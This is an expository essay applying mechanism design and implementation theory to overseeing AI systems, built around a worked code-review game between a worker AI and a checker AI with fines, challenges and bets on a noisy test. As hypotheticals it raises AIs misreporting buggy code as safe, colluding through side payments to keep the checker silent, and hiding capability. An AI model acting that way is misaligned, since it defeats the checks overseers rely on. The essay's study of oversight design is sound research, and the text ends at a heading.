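# Multi-stage games for overseeing AI systems with private information: making the intended behaviour the only equilibrium

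## The problem: one intended equilibrium among many

Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for people or firms who know things the rule-writer does not, so that their own interests lead them to the result the rule-writer wants. It is part of mechanism design, the wider study of such rules. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's prize in economics, traces mechanism design to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960. A few economists have recently applied the same tools to AI systems, whose knowledge, aims and abilities are only partly visible to their operators.

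Suppose a company uses one AI system, the worker, to write code and another, the checker, to review it. The worker knows whether each piece of code is safe or buggy and reports it as one or the other. The checker may also know, or may only have a good guess. The overseer, the person or institution responsible for both systems, cannot tell whether the code is safe, but can set the rules beforehand: who reports first, whether the checker may challenge a report of "safe", when someone runs an expensive test, and how each system's reward depends on what happens.

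Such a set of rules is a mechanism. In Hurwicz's formulation, the participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) states the designer's problem. The state θ covers everything relevant that the players know and the designer does not, and f(θ) is the outcome the designer intends in that state. In code review, f(θ) is "merge" when the code is safe and "send back" when it is buggy. The overseer never observes θ, so it cannot simply order f(θ). It has to choose the same mechanism for every state and hope that players who know θ will reach f(θ).

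### Strategies, equilibria and a small tree

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a strategy as a plan that gives an action for every point at which a player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne concedes that this is an odd use of the word, but it matters here because multi-stage mechanisms rely heavily on off-path moves, which nobody makes in equilibrium but whose consequences keep players from deviating.

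A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, s* is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies.

In Osborne's first example, a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent decides whether to fight or acquiesce.

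| Course of play | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent acquiesces | 2 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

We can solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, so it acquiesces. The entrant can predict this, so it enters, because it gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out.

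The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. Entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would abandon if the entrant did enter.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a single point which the player moving there can distinguish from all others. It includes everything that follows, and if it contains one point, it contains every point that a player cannot tell apart from it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Fighting is not optimal in the subgame that starts with the incumbent's decision after entry, so the equilibrium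 with the empty threat is not subgame-perfect. Moore and Repullo applied this idea to mechanism design, where adding stages and requiring threats to be credible may eliminate unwanted equilibria.

Subgame perfection can leave more than one equilibrium when a player is indifferent between actions. In Osborne's variant of the entry game, fighting gives the incumbent a payoff of 1, the same as acquiescing, so backward induction cannot determine which the incumbent chooses. Subgame perfection then allows both entry followed by acquiescence and no entry under a threat to fight. An overseer who relies on a player's choice at a late stage therefore has to make that choice strictly better for the player than the alternatives.

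### Two AIs paid for agreeing

Suppose the overseer uses no stages and asks the worker and the checker separately, at the same time, whether the code is safe. Both know the answer. Each earns 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise.

| | Checker reports "safe" | Checker reports "buggy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker reports "safe" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Worker reports "buggy" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the code is buggy, two reports of "buggy" form a Nash equilibrium, and so do two reports of "safe". The payments don't depend on the truth, so the same equilibria exist when the code is safe. Across the two states, the AIs have four ways to agree for certain, and only the first serves the overseer: both tell the truth, both report the opposite, both always say "safe", or both always say "buggy". There is also an equilibrium in which both toss fair coins and match half the time.

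Moore and Repullo describe the general version, in which every player announces the whole state. If they all announce the same θ, the mechanism delivers f(θ). Otherwise it delivers an outcome they all dislike. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is everyone announcing the same false state.

A mechanism of this kind achieves partial implementation, meaning that the intended outcome is an equilibrium outcome, but others may exist. Much of mechanism design reasonably stops there, because the revelation principle greatly narrows the search for a good mechanism. The principle says that for any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, there is a mechanism in which players simply report their private information, and honest reporting is an equilibrium that produces the same outcome. But it doesn't guarantee anything about that mechanism's other equilibria.

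Moore and Repullo doubt that players will coordinate on honesty just because it is the obvious choice, mainly because they may all prefer a dishonest equilibrium. In their example, a manager wants a team to work hard, but the team would rather shirk. If some equilibrium lets everybody shirk, it is reasonable to expect the team to choose it. The code-review table has the same feature if each AI earns 2 instead of 1 for merged code, because finished tasks bring reward. Whenever the code is buggy, both AIs then do better by agreeing on "safe" than by agreeing on the truth.

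This problem occurs in markets. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. When valuations are spread evenly, one equilibrium of this auction realises as much of the gains from trade as any mechanism with voluntary participation could. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a finding by Leininger, Linhart and Radner that the auction has uncountably many other equilibria, some of which realise no gains. It also cites Robert Wilson's analysis of auctions that sell a divisible good at one uniform price. Bidders in these auctions can divide the good among themselves at a very low price if each bids high for any quantity below its expected share, which deters the others from trying to take more. According to the economist Paul Klemperer, tacit collusion of exactly this kind troubled the British electricity market.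 This evidence is about firms, and it shows only that players with money at stake do find equilibria the designer did not want.

Full implementation is the stronger requirement that every equilibrium give an intended outcome. At least one equilibrium must exist, since a game with none would otherwise qualify. Authors use the labels differently. The Academy calls this condition "weak" implementation and reserves "full" for mechanisms in which every intended outcome also arises in some equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström, in their survey of the field, also require the equilibrium outcomes to match the intended set in each state. The definitions agree when the overseer intends exactly one outcome per state, as in code review.

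### What "the only equilibrium" can mean

The claim that good behaviour is the only equilibrium may mean that only one set of strategies is an equilibrium, that all equilibria lead to the same outcome, or that all equilibrium outcomes share some property.

Uniqueness of the strategy profile is the most demanding kind, and an overseer seldom needs it, because two profiles can differ only in what a player would do at a point that play never reaches. In one of Osborne's games, a player can end the game immediately. The player has two strategies that begin with that move, because a strategy must also specify what the player would do later if the game continued. Someone watching the game could not tell which of the two the player was using.

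Most theorems guarantee a unique equilibrium outcome rather than a unique equilibrium. Moore and Repullo require f(θ) to be the only equilibrium outcome in state θ. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023), a paper on voting and similar procedures, also defines implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium by outcomes. It requires every equilibrium to lead to an acceptable outcome and every acceptable outcome to result from some equilibrium. Neither definition limits how many equilibrium strategy profiles can lead to the same outcome.

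The loosest claim allows equilibria with different outcomes, as long as they all have the property the overseer cares about, such as no buggy code being merged. This may be enough, but the property can fail if the players expect different equilibria. Suppose two checkers both know of a bug, and one challenge is enough to stop the code. Each would rather file a challenge than let the code through, but would prefer the other to file. In one equilibrium the first checker files, in another the second does, and the bug is caught either way. But if each expects the other to file, neither does, and the bug gets through. The game also has an equilibrium in which both checkers randomise and the bug sometimes gets through, so anyone making a claim about "every equilibrium" needs to say whether it covers random strategies.

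*Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out the same kind of gap in Moore and Repullo's general mechanism. When several outcomes are acceptable, the players have to agree on which one to announce, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that they do. The preprint's risk-sharing mechanism avoids this problem by having players post price schedules in turn and letting the last mover choose the allocation.

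### Who knows what

Moore and Repullo work mostly with complete information, which means that the players know one another's preferences and the relevant facts, even though the designer does not. For example, two firms that trade regularly may know each other's costs even though no court could establish them. In an auction, by contrast, each bidder typically has private information, because only it knows its own valuation. The designer, here the overseer, lacks the players' information in both cases.

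If the two AIs had complete information, the checker would know whether the code is safe and what the worker's goals are, the worker would know the same about the checker, each would know that the other knows, and so on. That is a lot to assume of two trained neural networks, and the theory relies heavily on it. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that for many intended rules, even a tiny departure from complete information brings back undesirable equilibria.

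John Harsanyi's 1967 method for handling private information adds an opening chance move that assigns each player a type, which is a full description of what that player privately knows, wants and can do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes this as turning ignorance about the game into ignorance about a state variable. However, adding the chance move tends to leave the game without proper subgames.

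In code review, for example, suppose each piece of code has a one-in-five chance of being buggy. The worker sees which kind it has and reports. A report of "buggy" ends the game and sends the code back. After a report of "safe", the checker, which this time cannot see the truth, accepts or challenges. It cannot tell whether it is at the point in the tree that follows safe code or the one that follows buggy code, so no subgame can begin at either point. None can begin at the worker's decisions either, because what follows each one includes only one of the checker's two points. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is automatically subgame-perfect, and the test for empty threats does not rule out any equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that proper subgames are generally rare when players cannot observe everything that has happened.

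An unintended equilibrium can do considerable damage. Suppose the checker always loses by challenging, and the worker would rather have its code sent back than face a challenge. In one Nash equilibrium, the checker plans to challenge every report of "safe", so the worker reports everything as buggy. The company then throws away all its good code because of a threat the checker would never want to carry out.

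Perfect Bayesian equilibrium fixes this by adding beliefs. An information set is a group of points in the game that the player to move cannot tell apart. At each information set, the player assigns probabilities to those points, and its strategy from there on must be optimal given those probabilities. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, introduce it as the counterpart of subgame perfection for games that may have no proper subgames. Bayes' rule determines the probabilities at information sets that equilibrium play reaches. If 80 per cent of code is safe and 20 per cent is buggy, and the worker reports all the safe code and half the buggy code as "safe", the checker should put the chance of a bug after a "safe" report at 10/90, or one in nine. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the checker's empty threat because no belief would make a challenge optimal.

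Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require beliefs at every information set, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. Bayes' rule cannot determine beliefs at these unreached sets, because reaching them has probability zero. Sequential equilibrium therefore requires these beliefs to be the limit of beliefs derived from strategies in which every move has at least a small chance of occurring. Many different beliefs can still meet this condition, and some can support bad equilibria.

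### AI systems as players

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, its research agenda for economists, the UK AI Security Institute asks for incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. It wants these because capabilities will grow in ways nobody can fully anticipate, and it hopes that methods which treat an AI system as a strategic player will hold up better as that happens. The Institute also asks whether the standard equilibrium concepts suit AI systems, since subgame perfection may be too narrow for players that can credibly commit in advance. When it announced the first grants of its Alignment Project in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund stood at £27 million. One grant went to a mechanism-design project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues.

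The preliminary paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) addresses the worry that an AI system may not have preferences for a mechanism to work on. On a literal reading, the system's preferences are its rewards. But developers first train a system to predict text and then modify its rewards in complicated ways, so it is hard to know what the system ends up pursuing. The paper treats this as the overseer's uncertainty. The other reading comes from the economic tradition of revealed preference. If a system's choices are coherent and stable enough, one can describe them as if the system were maximising some utility function, and "preference" is shorthand for that pattern.

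The as-if reading assumes less and seems safer for most purposes, but it holds only to the extent that the choices are consistent. The paper expects commercial pressure to make them more consistent, but this is a forecast. The reading is also harder to verify in multi-stage games, because the overseer needs to know what the worker would do after a challenge, and in a well-designed game challenges rarely or never happen. Ordinary use therefore provides almost no evidence of how the worker would respond, so the overseer must either issue challenges deliberately or assume that the worker's choices would follow the same pattern after one.

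In this framework, an AI system's type includes its preferences, its beliefs, the actions it can take and the information it can get, so an overseer may be unsure what the system wants and what it can do. The general results give conditions under which honest reporting and obedience can be an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues describe robust full implementation, which would also rule out the bad equilibria, as important but leave it to future work.

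## A challenge mechanism, stage by stage

Bad equilibria are easier to rule out when the players know the facts and only the overseer does not. For this case, Moore and Repullo designed a mechanism in which one player announces the state and another may challenge the announcement. If challenged, the first player pays a fine and must choose between two options. The designer picks the options so that a player who told the truth prefers one and a player who lied prefers the other. The choice therefore reveals whether the challenge was justified, and the challenger gains or loses accordingly.

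### The three stages

Moore and Repullo's simplest example has two possible states, C and L. Player 1 always prefers f(C), the outcome intended in state C, to f(L), so it is tempted to announce C even when the state is L.

1. Player 1 announces the state. If it announces L, the mechanism delivers f(L) and the game ends.
2. If player 1 announces C, player 2 either agrees or challenges. If it agrees, the mechanism delivers f(C) and the game ends.
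3. After a challenge, player 1 chooses between two other outcomes, x and y.

Moore and Repullo call x and y a "test pair". Player 1 prefers x to y in state C and y to x in state L, which is a preference reversal. In state L, player 2 prefers y to f(C), so it gains by challenging a lie. In state C, player 2 prefers f(C) to x, so it loses by challenging the truth. Player 1 prefers f(L) to y in state L, so it would rather tell the truth than lie and be challenged.

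Outcomes with all these properties are easier to find when the mechanism can move money between the players. Suppose player 1's utility is u₁(d, θ₁) − t₁, where d is a decision, θ₁ describes player 1's preferences and t₁ is what it pays. Player 1 announces θ₁, and player 2 either agrees or announces a different φ₁. After a challenge, player 1 chooses between x at a price of tₓ + Δ and y at a price of t_y + Δ, where

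u₁(x, θ₁) − tₓ > u₁(y, θ₁) − t_y

u₁(x, φ₁) − tₓ < u₁(y, φ₁) − t_y.

So player 1 chooses x if its announcement was true and y if the challenger is right. Player 1 pays the fine Δ either way, so the fine doesn't affect this choice, but it makes being challenged costly. Player 2 receives the fine on top of t_y if player 1 chooses y, and pays a fine of its own if player 1 chooses x. Moore and Repullo assume that utilities are bounded, so a large enough Δ outweighs anything player 1 could gain by lying. The players then repeat the procedure with their roles switched, to elicit player 2's preferences.

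After a challenge, the planner breaks even if the challenge was justified and collects 2Δ if it was not. With three or more players, the planner can give the 2Δ to a player who took no part in the dispute. Each player's preferences then need to be known to only one other player, who can act as the challenger.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through an example by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court could establish which. Both want the buyer to pay the true value. If the buyer announces "high", it pays 14. If the buyer announces "low", it pays 10 unless the seller challenges. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If the buyer declines, a coin toss decides who gets the good.

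If the good is worth 14, buying it for 6 gives the buyer 8, while the coin toss is worth only 7. The buyer accepts, and the seller collects 15 instead of 10, so the seller challenges. A buyer who lied ends up with 14 − 6 − 9 = −1, instead of the 0 it would have got by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, buying gives the buyer 4 and the coin toss is worth 5, so the buyer declines. The seller then owes a fine of 9 and ends up worse off than if it had accepted the 10, so it has no reason to challenge an honest buyer.

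### The code-review game

In the code-review example, both AIs know whether the code is safe or buggy, and the worker moves first. If it reports "buggy", it gets 2 and the game ends. If it reports "safe", it gets 6 unless the checker challenges. After a challenge, the worker pays a fine of 10 instead of getting the 6, and is offered a bet on a test run. If the worker accepts the bet, it wins 5 if the code passes and loses 5 if the code fails. The checker gets 0 if it doesn't challenge. If it does, it gains 3 when the worker declines the bet and loses 3 when the worker accepts.

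Safe code passes the test 90 per cent of the time and buggy code 20 per cent. For safe code, the bet is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 on average. For buggy code, it is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. If both AIs maximise their average payoff, the game looks like this:

| Course of play | Worker's payoff if code is safe | Worker's payoff if code is buggy | Checker's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
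| Worker reports "buggy" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Worker reports "safe", checker is silent | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Checker challenges, worker declines the bet | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Checker challenges, worker accepts the bet | −6 | −13 | −3 |

Suppose the code is safe. After a challenge, the worker gets −6 by accepting the bet and −10 by declining it, so it accepts. The checker would then lose 3 by challenging, so it stays silent. The worker can therefore report "safe" and get 6, more than the 2 it would get for reporting "buggy".

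If the code is buggy, the worker declines the bet, because −10 is better than −13. The checker gains 3 by challenging a report of "safe", so it would challenge. The worker would therefore get −10 for lying and 2 for telling the truth, so it reports "buggy".

At every decision, one option is strictly better than the other, so randomising adds no further equilibria. In each state, the only subgame-perfect outcome is a true report with no challenge.

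This result depends on the order of moves. If the code is buggy, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the worker reports "safe" and plans to accept the bet if challenged. The checker stays silent because it expects to lose 3, and the worker collects 6. But a challenged worker would do better to decline the bet, so its plan is an empty threat and the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

The worker has to pay the same fine whether it accepts or declines the bet, or at least close enough to the same that the fine doesn't change its choice. This may seem unfair to a worker that told the truth. But suppose the overseer cancelled the fine for any worker that accepted the bet. A worker that had lied about buggy code would then get −3 by accepting and −10 by declining, so it would accept, just as an honest worker would. The checker would lose 3 by challenging, so it would stop, and the worker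 could report all its code as safe without being challenged.

The fine of 10 is larger than the equilibrium requires. With no fine, a worker caught lying would still lose the 6 and end up with 0, which is less than the 2 it gets for the truth. A larger fine gives some protection against a worker that doubts whether the checker will act. With the fine at 10, lying is unprofitable as long as the worker thinks a lie has more than a one-in-four chance of being challenged. Without the fine, that chance would have to exceed two in three. However, a larger fine also makes honest reports of "safe" riskier. If the worker thinks the checker will challenge safe code more than a third of the time, it does better to call that code buggy and take the 2. With no fine, it would report "safe" however often it expected a false challenge.

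The checker can challenge only a report of "safe". Aghion, Fehr and colleagues describe a buyer-seller game with the same one-sided feature, which Moore called a "simple mechanism" in 1992, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Being able to challenge one report is enough when the player making it is tempted to lie in only one direction. Here, a worker with safe code has no reason to call it buggy unless it fears a false challenge. If the worker gained from hiding good code, for example because it wanted to appear less capable, the overseer would also need a way to challenge reports of "buggy".

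All of this assumes that the AIs cannot make side deals. A worker caught lying would lose 16 if challenged, while the checker would gain only 3, so both would be better off if the worker gave the checker something between 3 and 16 to stay silent.

### Where the preference reversal comes from

In Hart and Moore's example, the test works because a buyer who values the good more will pay more for it. The worker has no such valuation, since a given reward is worth the same to it whether the code is safe or buggy. The first three rows of the table are the same in both states, and only the bet on the test differs.

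Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, study this situation, in which the players want the same things in every state. In their example, a government is deciding whether to approve a construction project. The construction firm wants to build and an environmental organisation wants to stop the project, regardless of how much damage it would do. Moore and Repullo's result does not apply to such players because it relies on preferences that vary with the state, so Banerjee and colleagues let the players submit evidence. They also show that if neither the players' preferences nor the available evidence differs between two states, every mechanism has the same equilibria in both, and so none can guarantee a different outcome in each.

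The difference in the code-review game comes from the test, which makes "accept the bet" a better gamble when the code is safe. The worker's attitude to reward never changes. Moore and Repullo use gambles in a similar way in one of their applications, a contract between two partners who share the risks of a project. Both partners know how much each has earned from it, but outsiders do not. The partners are less averse to risk when they are richer, so the mechanism can offer a gamble that a partner would take after a good result and refuse after a bad one. Unlike in code review, the odds stay the same and the partner's willingness to take them changes.

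The test passes one in five pieces of buggy code and fails one in ten pieces of safe code, so an overseer relying on a single run would often draw the wrong conclusion. The worker, however, already knows which kind of code it has, and it bases its choice on the bet's average value before anyone runs the test. Its choice can therefore distinguish buggy code from safe code perfectly even though the test is noisy, provided the worker knows the pass rates and cares about the average.

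To see how different the pass rates have to be, suppose the bet pays a if the code passes and costs b if it fails. If the code passes with probability p, the bet is worth

pa − (1 − p)b = (a + b)(p − m), where m = b/(a + b).

The worker accepts the bet when p is above m, the pass rate at which the bet breaks even. The preference reversal therefore requires m to lie between the pass rates of buggy and safe code. In the original game m is 50 per cent, well between those pass rates of 20 and 90 per cent.

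If safe code and buggy code pass equally often, no value of m lies between their pass rates. The bet is then worth the same in both states, so the worker responds to a challenge the same way whether or not it lied. This makes the table identical in both states, so the equilibria are identical too.

Any difference in pass rates is enough, however, if the overseer can set the stakes freely. Suppose safe code passes 90 per cent of the time and buggy code 80 per cent. The worker would now accept the original bet in both cases, because it is worth 4 for safe code and 3 for buggy code. But a bet that pays 12 for a pass and costs 68 for a failure breaks even at 85 per cent, so it is worth 4 for safe code and −4 for buggy code. If the pass rates were 52 and 50 per cent, a bet with the same expected values would have to pay 196 for a pass and cost 204 for a failure.

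The required stakes grow quickly as the pass rates get closer. A risk-averse worker may refuse the larger bets even when its code is safe, and an overseer may have no way to impose a loss of 204. The overseer also has to know both pass rates accurately enough to set the break-even point between them. A rough estimate is enough when the rates are 90 and 20 per cent, but not when they are 52 and 50.

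*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) uses bets in the same way and illustrates them with a deck of cards. One person draws a card, and another knows that a black card is missing from the deck. The second person offers to take a bet that wins $0.99 if the card is red and loses $1 if it is black. On average, this bet loses half a cent with a full deck but gains about one and a half cents with one black card missing. Taking the bet therefore shows that the second person believes the deck is incomplete, although no single card could prove it.

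In Banerjee and Chen's mechanism, the challenger takes the bet. In code review, the overseer could likewise have the checker take the bet, paying it 5 if the challenged code fails the test and charging it 5 if the code passes. A challenge would be worth 3 when the code is buggy and −4 when it is safe, so the checker would challenge only lies, and the worker would not need to choose anything. But the overseer would have to run the test after every challenge. In the three-stage version, the worker declines the bet after a justified challenge, so the overseer would run the test only after a false challenge.

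Banerjee and Chen also show that different frequencies are not enough if a player can manipulate the evidence. In their example, a plaintiff has a strong document in 60 per cent of cases with medium damages and 40 per cent of cases with high damages. A plaintiff with medium damages who has the document can withhold it a third of the time, so that it appears in 40 per cent of both kinds of case and the court cannot tell them apart. Similarly, in code review, a worker may be able to write buggy code that passes the test as often as safe code does. The relevant pass rate for buggy code is therefore the highest the worker can achieve, which may be well above the rate for ordinary mistakes.

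### What the checker adds

The overseer could do without the checker, run the test after every report of "safe", and reward the worker based on the result. Suppose the worker still gets 2 for reporting "buggy", but for reporting "safe" it gets 7 if the code passes and loses 3 if it fails. Reporting "safe" then yields an average of 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6 for safe code and 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1 for buggy code. The worker therefore reports truthfully, and its average reward is the same as in the three-stage game. The worker is also the only player, so no other player's expectations can support a bad equilibrium.

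The drawback is that the overseer runs the expensive test often. If 80 of every 100 pieces of code are safe, it runs the test 80 times. With the checker, it runs no tests in equilibrium, because the checker never challenges a true report and the worker never makes a false one. The overseer must still be able to run the test, and both AIs must believe that it would, because the bet makes the worker's choice after a challenge depend on the truth.

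Random audits would reduce the number of tests without a second AI, but they require larger penalties. Suppose a report of "safe" earns the worker 6, the overseer tests a fraction q of these reports, and a failed test reduces the worker's payoff by P. Lying about buggy code then yields 6 − 0.8qP, which is less than the 2 for honesty only if qP is greater than 5. The penalty therefore has to exceed 50 if the overseer tests one report in ten, and 500 if it tests one in a hundred. Because the test is noisy, some honest workers would incur these penalties too.

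*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) analyses this trade-off for exact checks. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them in class. Let γ be the lowest grade the teacher gives to any honest student, and let −ξ be the lowest grade the teacher can give as a punishment. A student who reports a score t above γ is retested with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ). This probability makes a false report worth exactly γ on average, so no student gains by lying. With γ at 0.5, the teacher retests 44 per cent of students who report 0.9 if the lowest punishment grade is 0. The share falls to 21 per cent if that grade is −1 and to 4 per cent if it is −9.

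Meir and colleagues prove that, among rules that always make truthful reporting optimal and never give an honest student less than their true score, this family best balances accurate grades against few retests. So when the penalty is limited, the teacher can avoid retests only by giving everyone the top grade. The code-review game avoids this limit because the checker's knowledge replaces the audits.

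But it also gives up the protection for honest reporters. Meir and colleagues want that protection to hold whatever the other participants do, because some people misreport by mistake or don't understand why honesty pays. In the code-review game, an honest worker facing a false challenge gets −6 on average, and only the checker's incentives prevent this. The checker must know whether the code is safe and correctly predict how the worker will respond to the bet, whereas a worker paid directly according to the test result needs to know only about its own code.

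## Which behaviours can be made the only outcome

The three-stage game makes honest review the only subgame-perfect outcome, but it covers only one rule, which is to merge safe code and send buggy code back. Implementation theory studies the general question of which rules f have a mechanism that makes f(θ) the only equilibrium outcome in every state θ. The answer depends on whether the mechanism has stages and on what the players know about one another.

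### Maskin monotonicity

Suppose that all the players know the state, and that they send their messages at the same time, in a single stage. In 1977 Eric Maskin found a condition that f must meet if such a mechanism is to make f(θ) the only Nash equilibrium outcome in every state. Write Lᵢ(a, θ) for the set of outcomes that player i likes no better than a in state θ. A rule f satisfies Maskin monotonicity if, for every two states θ and φ,

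if Lᵢ(f(θ), θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(f(θ), φ) for every player i, then f(φ) = f(θ).

In words, if the outcome intended in θ does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes to φ, it must also be intended in φ.

The code-review rule fails this condition. The game can end in four ways: the overseer merges the code, the overseer sends it back, the worker declines the bet after a challenge, or the worker accepts it. Merging gives the worker 6, its highest possible payoff, whether the code is safe or buggy. The checker's payoffs from the four endings are 0, 0, 3 and −3 in both states. So when the state changes from safe to buggy, merging does not fall relative to any other ending in either player's ranking, and monotonicity would require the overseer to merge the buggy code too.

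This rules out one-stage games. Suppose a one-stage game with these four endings has a Nash equilibrium in which safe code gets merged. The worker cannot get more than 6 by changing its message. The checker prefers only the declined bet to a merger, and it has no message that leads there. Both facts remain true when the code is buggy, so the same pair of messages is an equilibrium for buggy code, and the overseer merges it. Moore and Repullo use the same argument to show that no one-stage game could replace their three-stage example.

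Adding outcomes can make a non-monotonic rule monotonic. Suppose the overseer can also merge the code with a side bet that pays the worker 5 if a test fails and costs it 5 if the test passes. The bet is worth 3 on average for buggy code and −4 for safe code, so the worker prefers a plain merge when the code is safe and a merge with the bet when it is buggy. A plain merge therefore falls in the worker's ranking, relative to a merge with the bet, when the state changes from safe to buggy. A bet in the other direction does the same for sending code back when the state changes from buggy to safe, so the rule becomes monotonic. Monotonicity thus depends on whether there is a preference reversal involving the intended outcome itself.

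Rules that decide both whether to build a bridge and who pays for it tend to fail monotonicity. The condition seems mild when the only decision is whether to build, since a town that would build the bridge should presumably still build it if one household comes to want it more. In Moore and Repullo's version, each household is willing to pay 1 for the bridge, which costs less than the total they are willing to pay. If one household's willingness to pay rises to 100, the old arrangement becomes more attractive to that household and no less attractive to the others, so monotonicity forbids charging that household more than before.

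*Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) studies a two-stage mechanism whose outcome also violates the condition. One player sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and the other player picks an option and pays its price. Suppose the first player values option A at 2 and B at 0, while the second values them at 4 and 2. The first player can charge 1 for A, because the second then gets 3 from either option. If the second player's value for B drops to 0, the price of A rises to 2. A at a price of 1 is then no longer the outcome, even though it has not fallen in either player's ranking. The two-stage mechanism can enforce this efficient choice with its changing price, which no one-stage game can do in Nash equilibrium.

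Maskin also showed that monotonicity is enough with three or more players if the rule satisfies "no veto power", which means that an outcome must be acceptable whenever all players but one rank it first. With two players this condition would be far too strong, because each player's favourite outcome would have to be acceptable.

### What further stages add

Moore and Repullo's necessary condition for multi-stage mechanisms, Condition C, allows the preference reversal to occur away from the intended outcome. Write a Rⱼ(θ) b if player j likes a at least as much as b in state θ, and a Pⱼ(θ) b if it strictly prefers a. Let a be intended in θ but not in φ. Condition C requires a finite chain of outcomes a = a₀, a₁, …, aₘ = x, aₘ₊₁ = y, with m at least 1, such that

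- for each k from 0 to m − 1, some player j has aₖ Rⱼ(θ) aₖ₊₁;
- some player j has x Rⱼ(θ) y and y Pⱼ(φ) x.

The player may differ from one link to the next, and a single bound must limit the length of all the chains. Maskin monotonicity is the special case in which x = a.

The chain traces why an equilibrium breaks down. If a mechanism produces a in state θ, but a is not intended in state φ, then the same strategies cannot be an equilibrium in φ. If some player now prefers to deviate in the first stage, with everyone playing as before afterwards, there is a reversal at a. Otherwise, some deviation leads to a subgame, with outcome a₁, in which the old strategies are no longer an equilibrium. The player who could have deviated to that subgame in state θ chose not to, so that player liked a at least as much as a₁. The same reasoning then applies to a₁. Since the game has a limited number of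 stages, the chain must eventually reach a reversal.

In code review, let θ be safe code and φ be buggy code. The chain from θ to φ runs from merging to an accepted bet to a declined bet. The checker prefers merging to an accepted bet, and the worker's preference between accepting and declining the bet after a challenge reverses between the two states. The chain from φ to θ runs from sending the code back to a declined bet to an accepted bet. The game needs a third stage because the reversal involves neither of the intended outcomes, merging and sending the code back.

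Condition C is not quite sufficient. For three or more players, Moore and Repullo's stronger condition, C⁺, also requires a set B of outcomes that contains all the chains. In every state, each player must have a favourite in B, no two players may share a favourite, and no favourite may belong to a chain. For two players, C⁺⁺ also requires an outcome z that, in every state, both players like less than anything in the chains and no more than either player's favourites. The overseer needs z because it cannot tell who is lying when two players' announcements conflict, whereas with three players a lone dissenter stands out. Neither player would want to provoke z by lying.

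The mechanism behind the general theorem is much less natural than the code-review game. With three or more players, each one announces a state, an acceptable outcome and a whole number. If they all agree on the state and the outcome, they get that outcome. A lone dissenter can trigger the later stages. If the announcements differ more widely, whoever named the highest number chooses from B. This last case can never be an equilibrium, because someone could always have done better by naming a higher number. But it rules out bad equilibria by leaving players without a best reply, and the theory does not predict what they would do then. Moore and Repullo offer the mechanism to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

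In a 1990 paper, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen essentially closed the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions. Moore and Repullo explain that Abreu and Sen's Condition α strengthens C by also requiring that, at each link before the reversal, the player concerned does not already have its favourite outcome in B in state φ. A player who already had it would have no reason to move along the chain. With three or more players and no veto power, Condition α is sufficient.

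Divisible rewards make these conditions easy to satisfy. Moore and Repullo consider a fixed stock of a good, such as money, that every player wants more of and the mechanism can divide freely. Each player's favourite outcome is to get the whole stock, so no two players share a favourite. Intended outcomes give every player some of the good, so they are nobody's favourite. If every two states differ in at least one player's preferences, Condition C holds with chains short enough for a three-stage mechanism. With three or more players, any rule's intended outcome can then be made the only subgame-perfect outcome. With two players, this also requires that the mechanism can destroy enough of the good, so that the outcome where both get nothing can serve as z.

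Numerical rewards seem to be the right kind of economic good for an overseer to give its AIs, but the overseer still needs something like the test in code review to make the AIs' preferences differ between states.

### Virtual implementation

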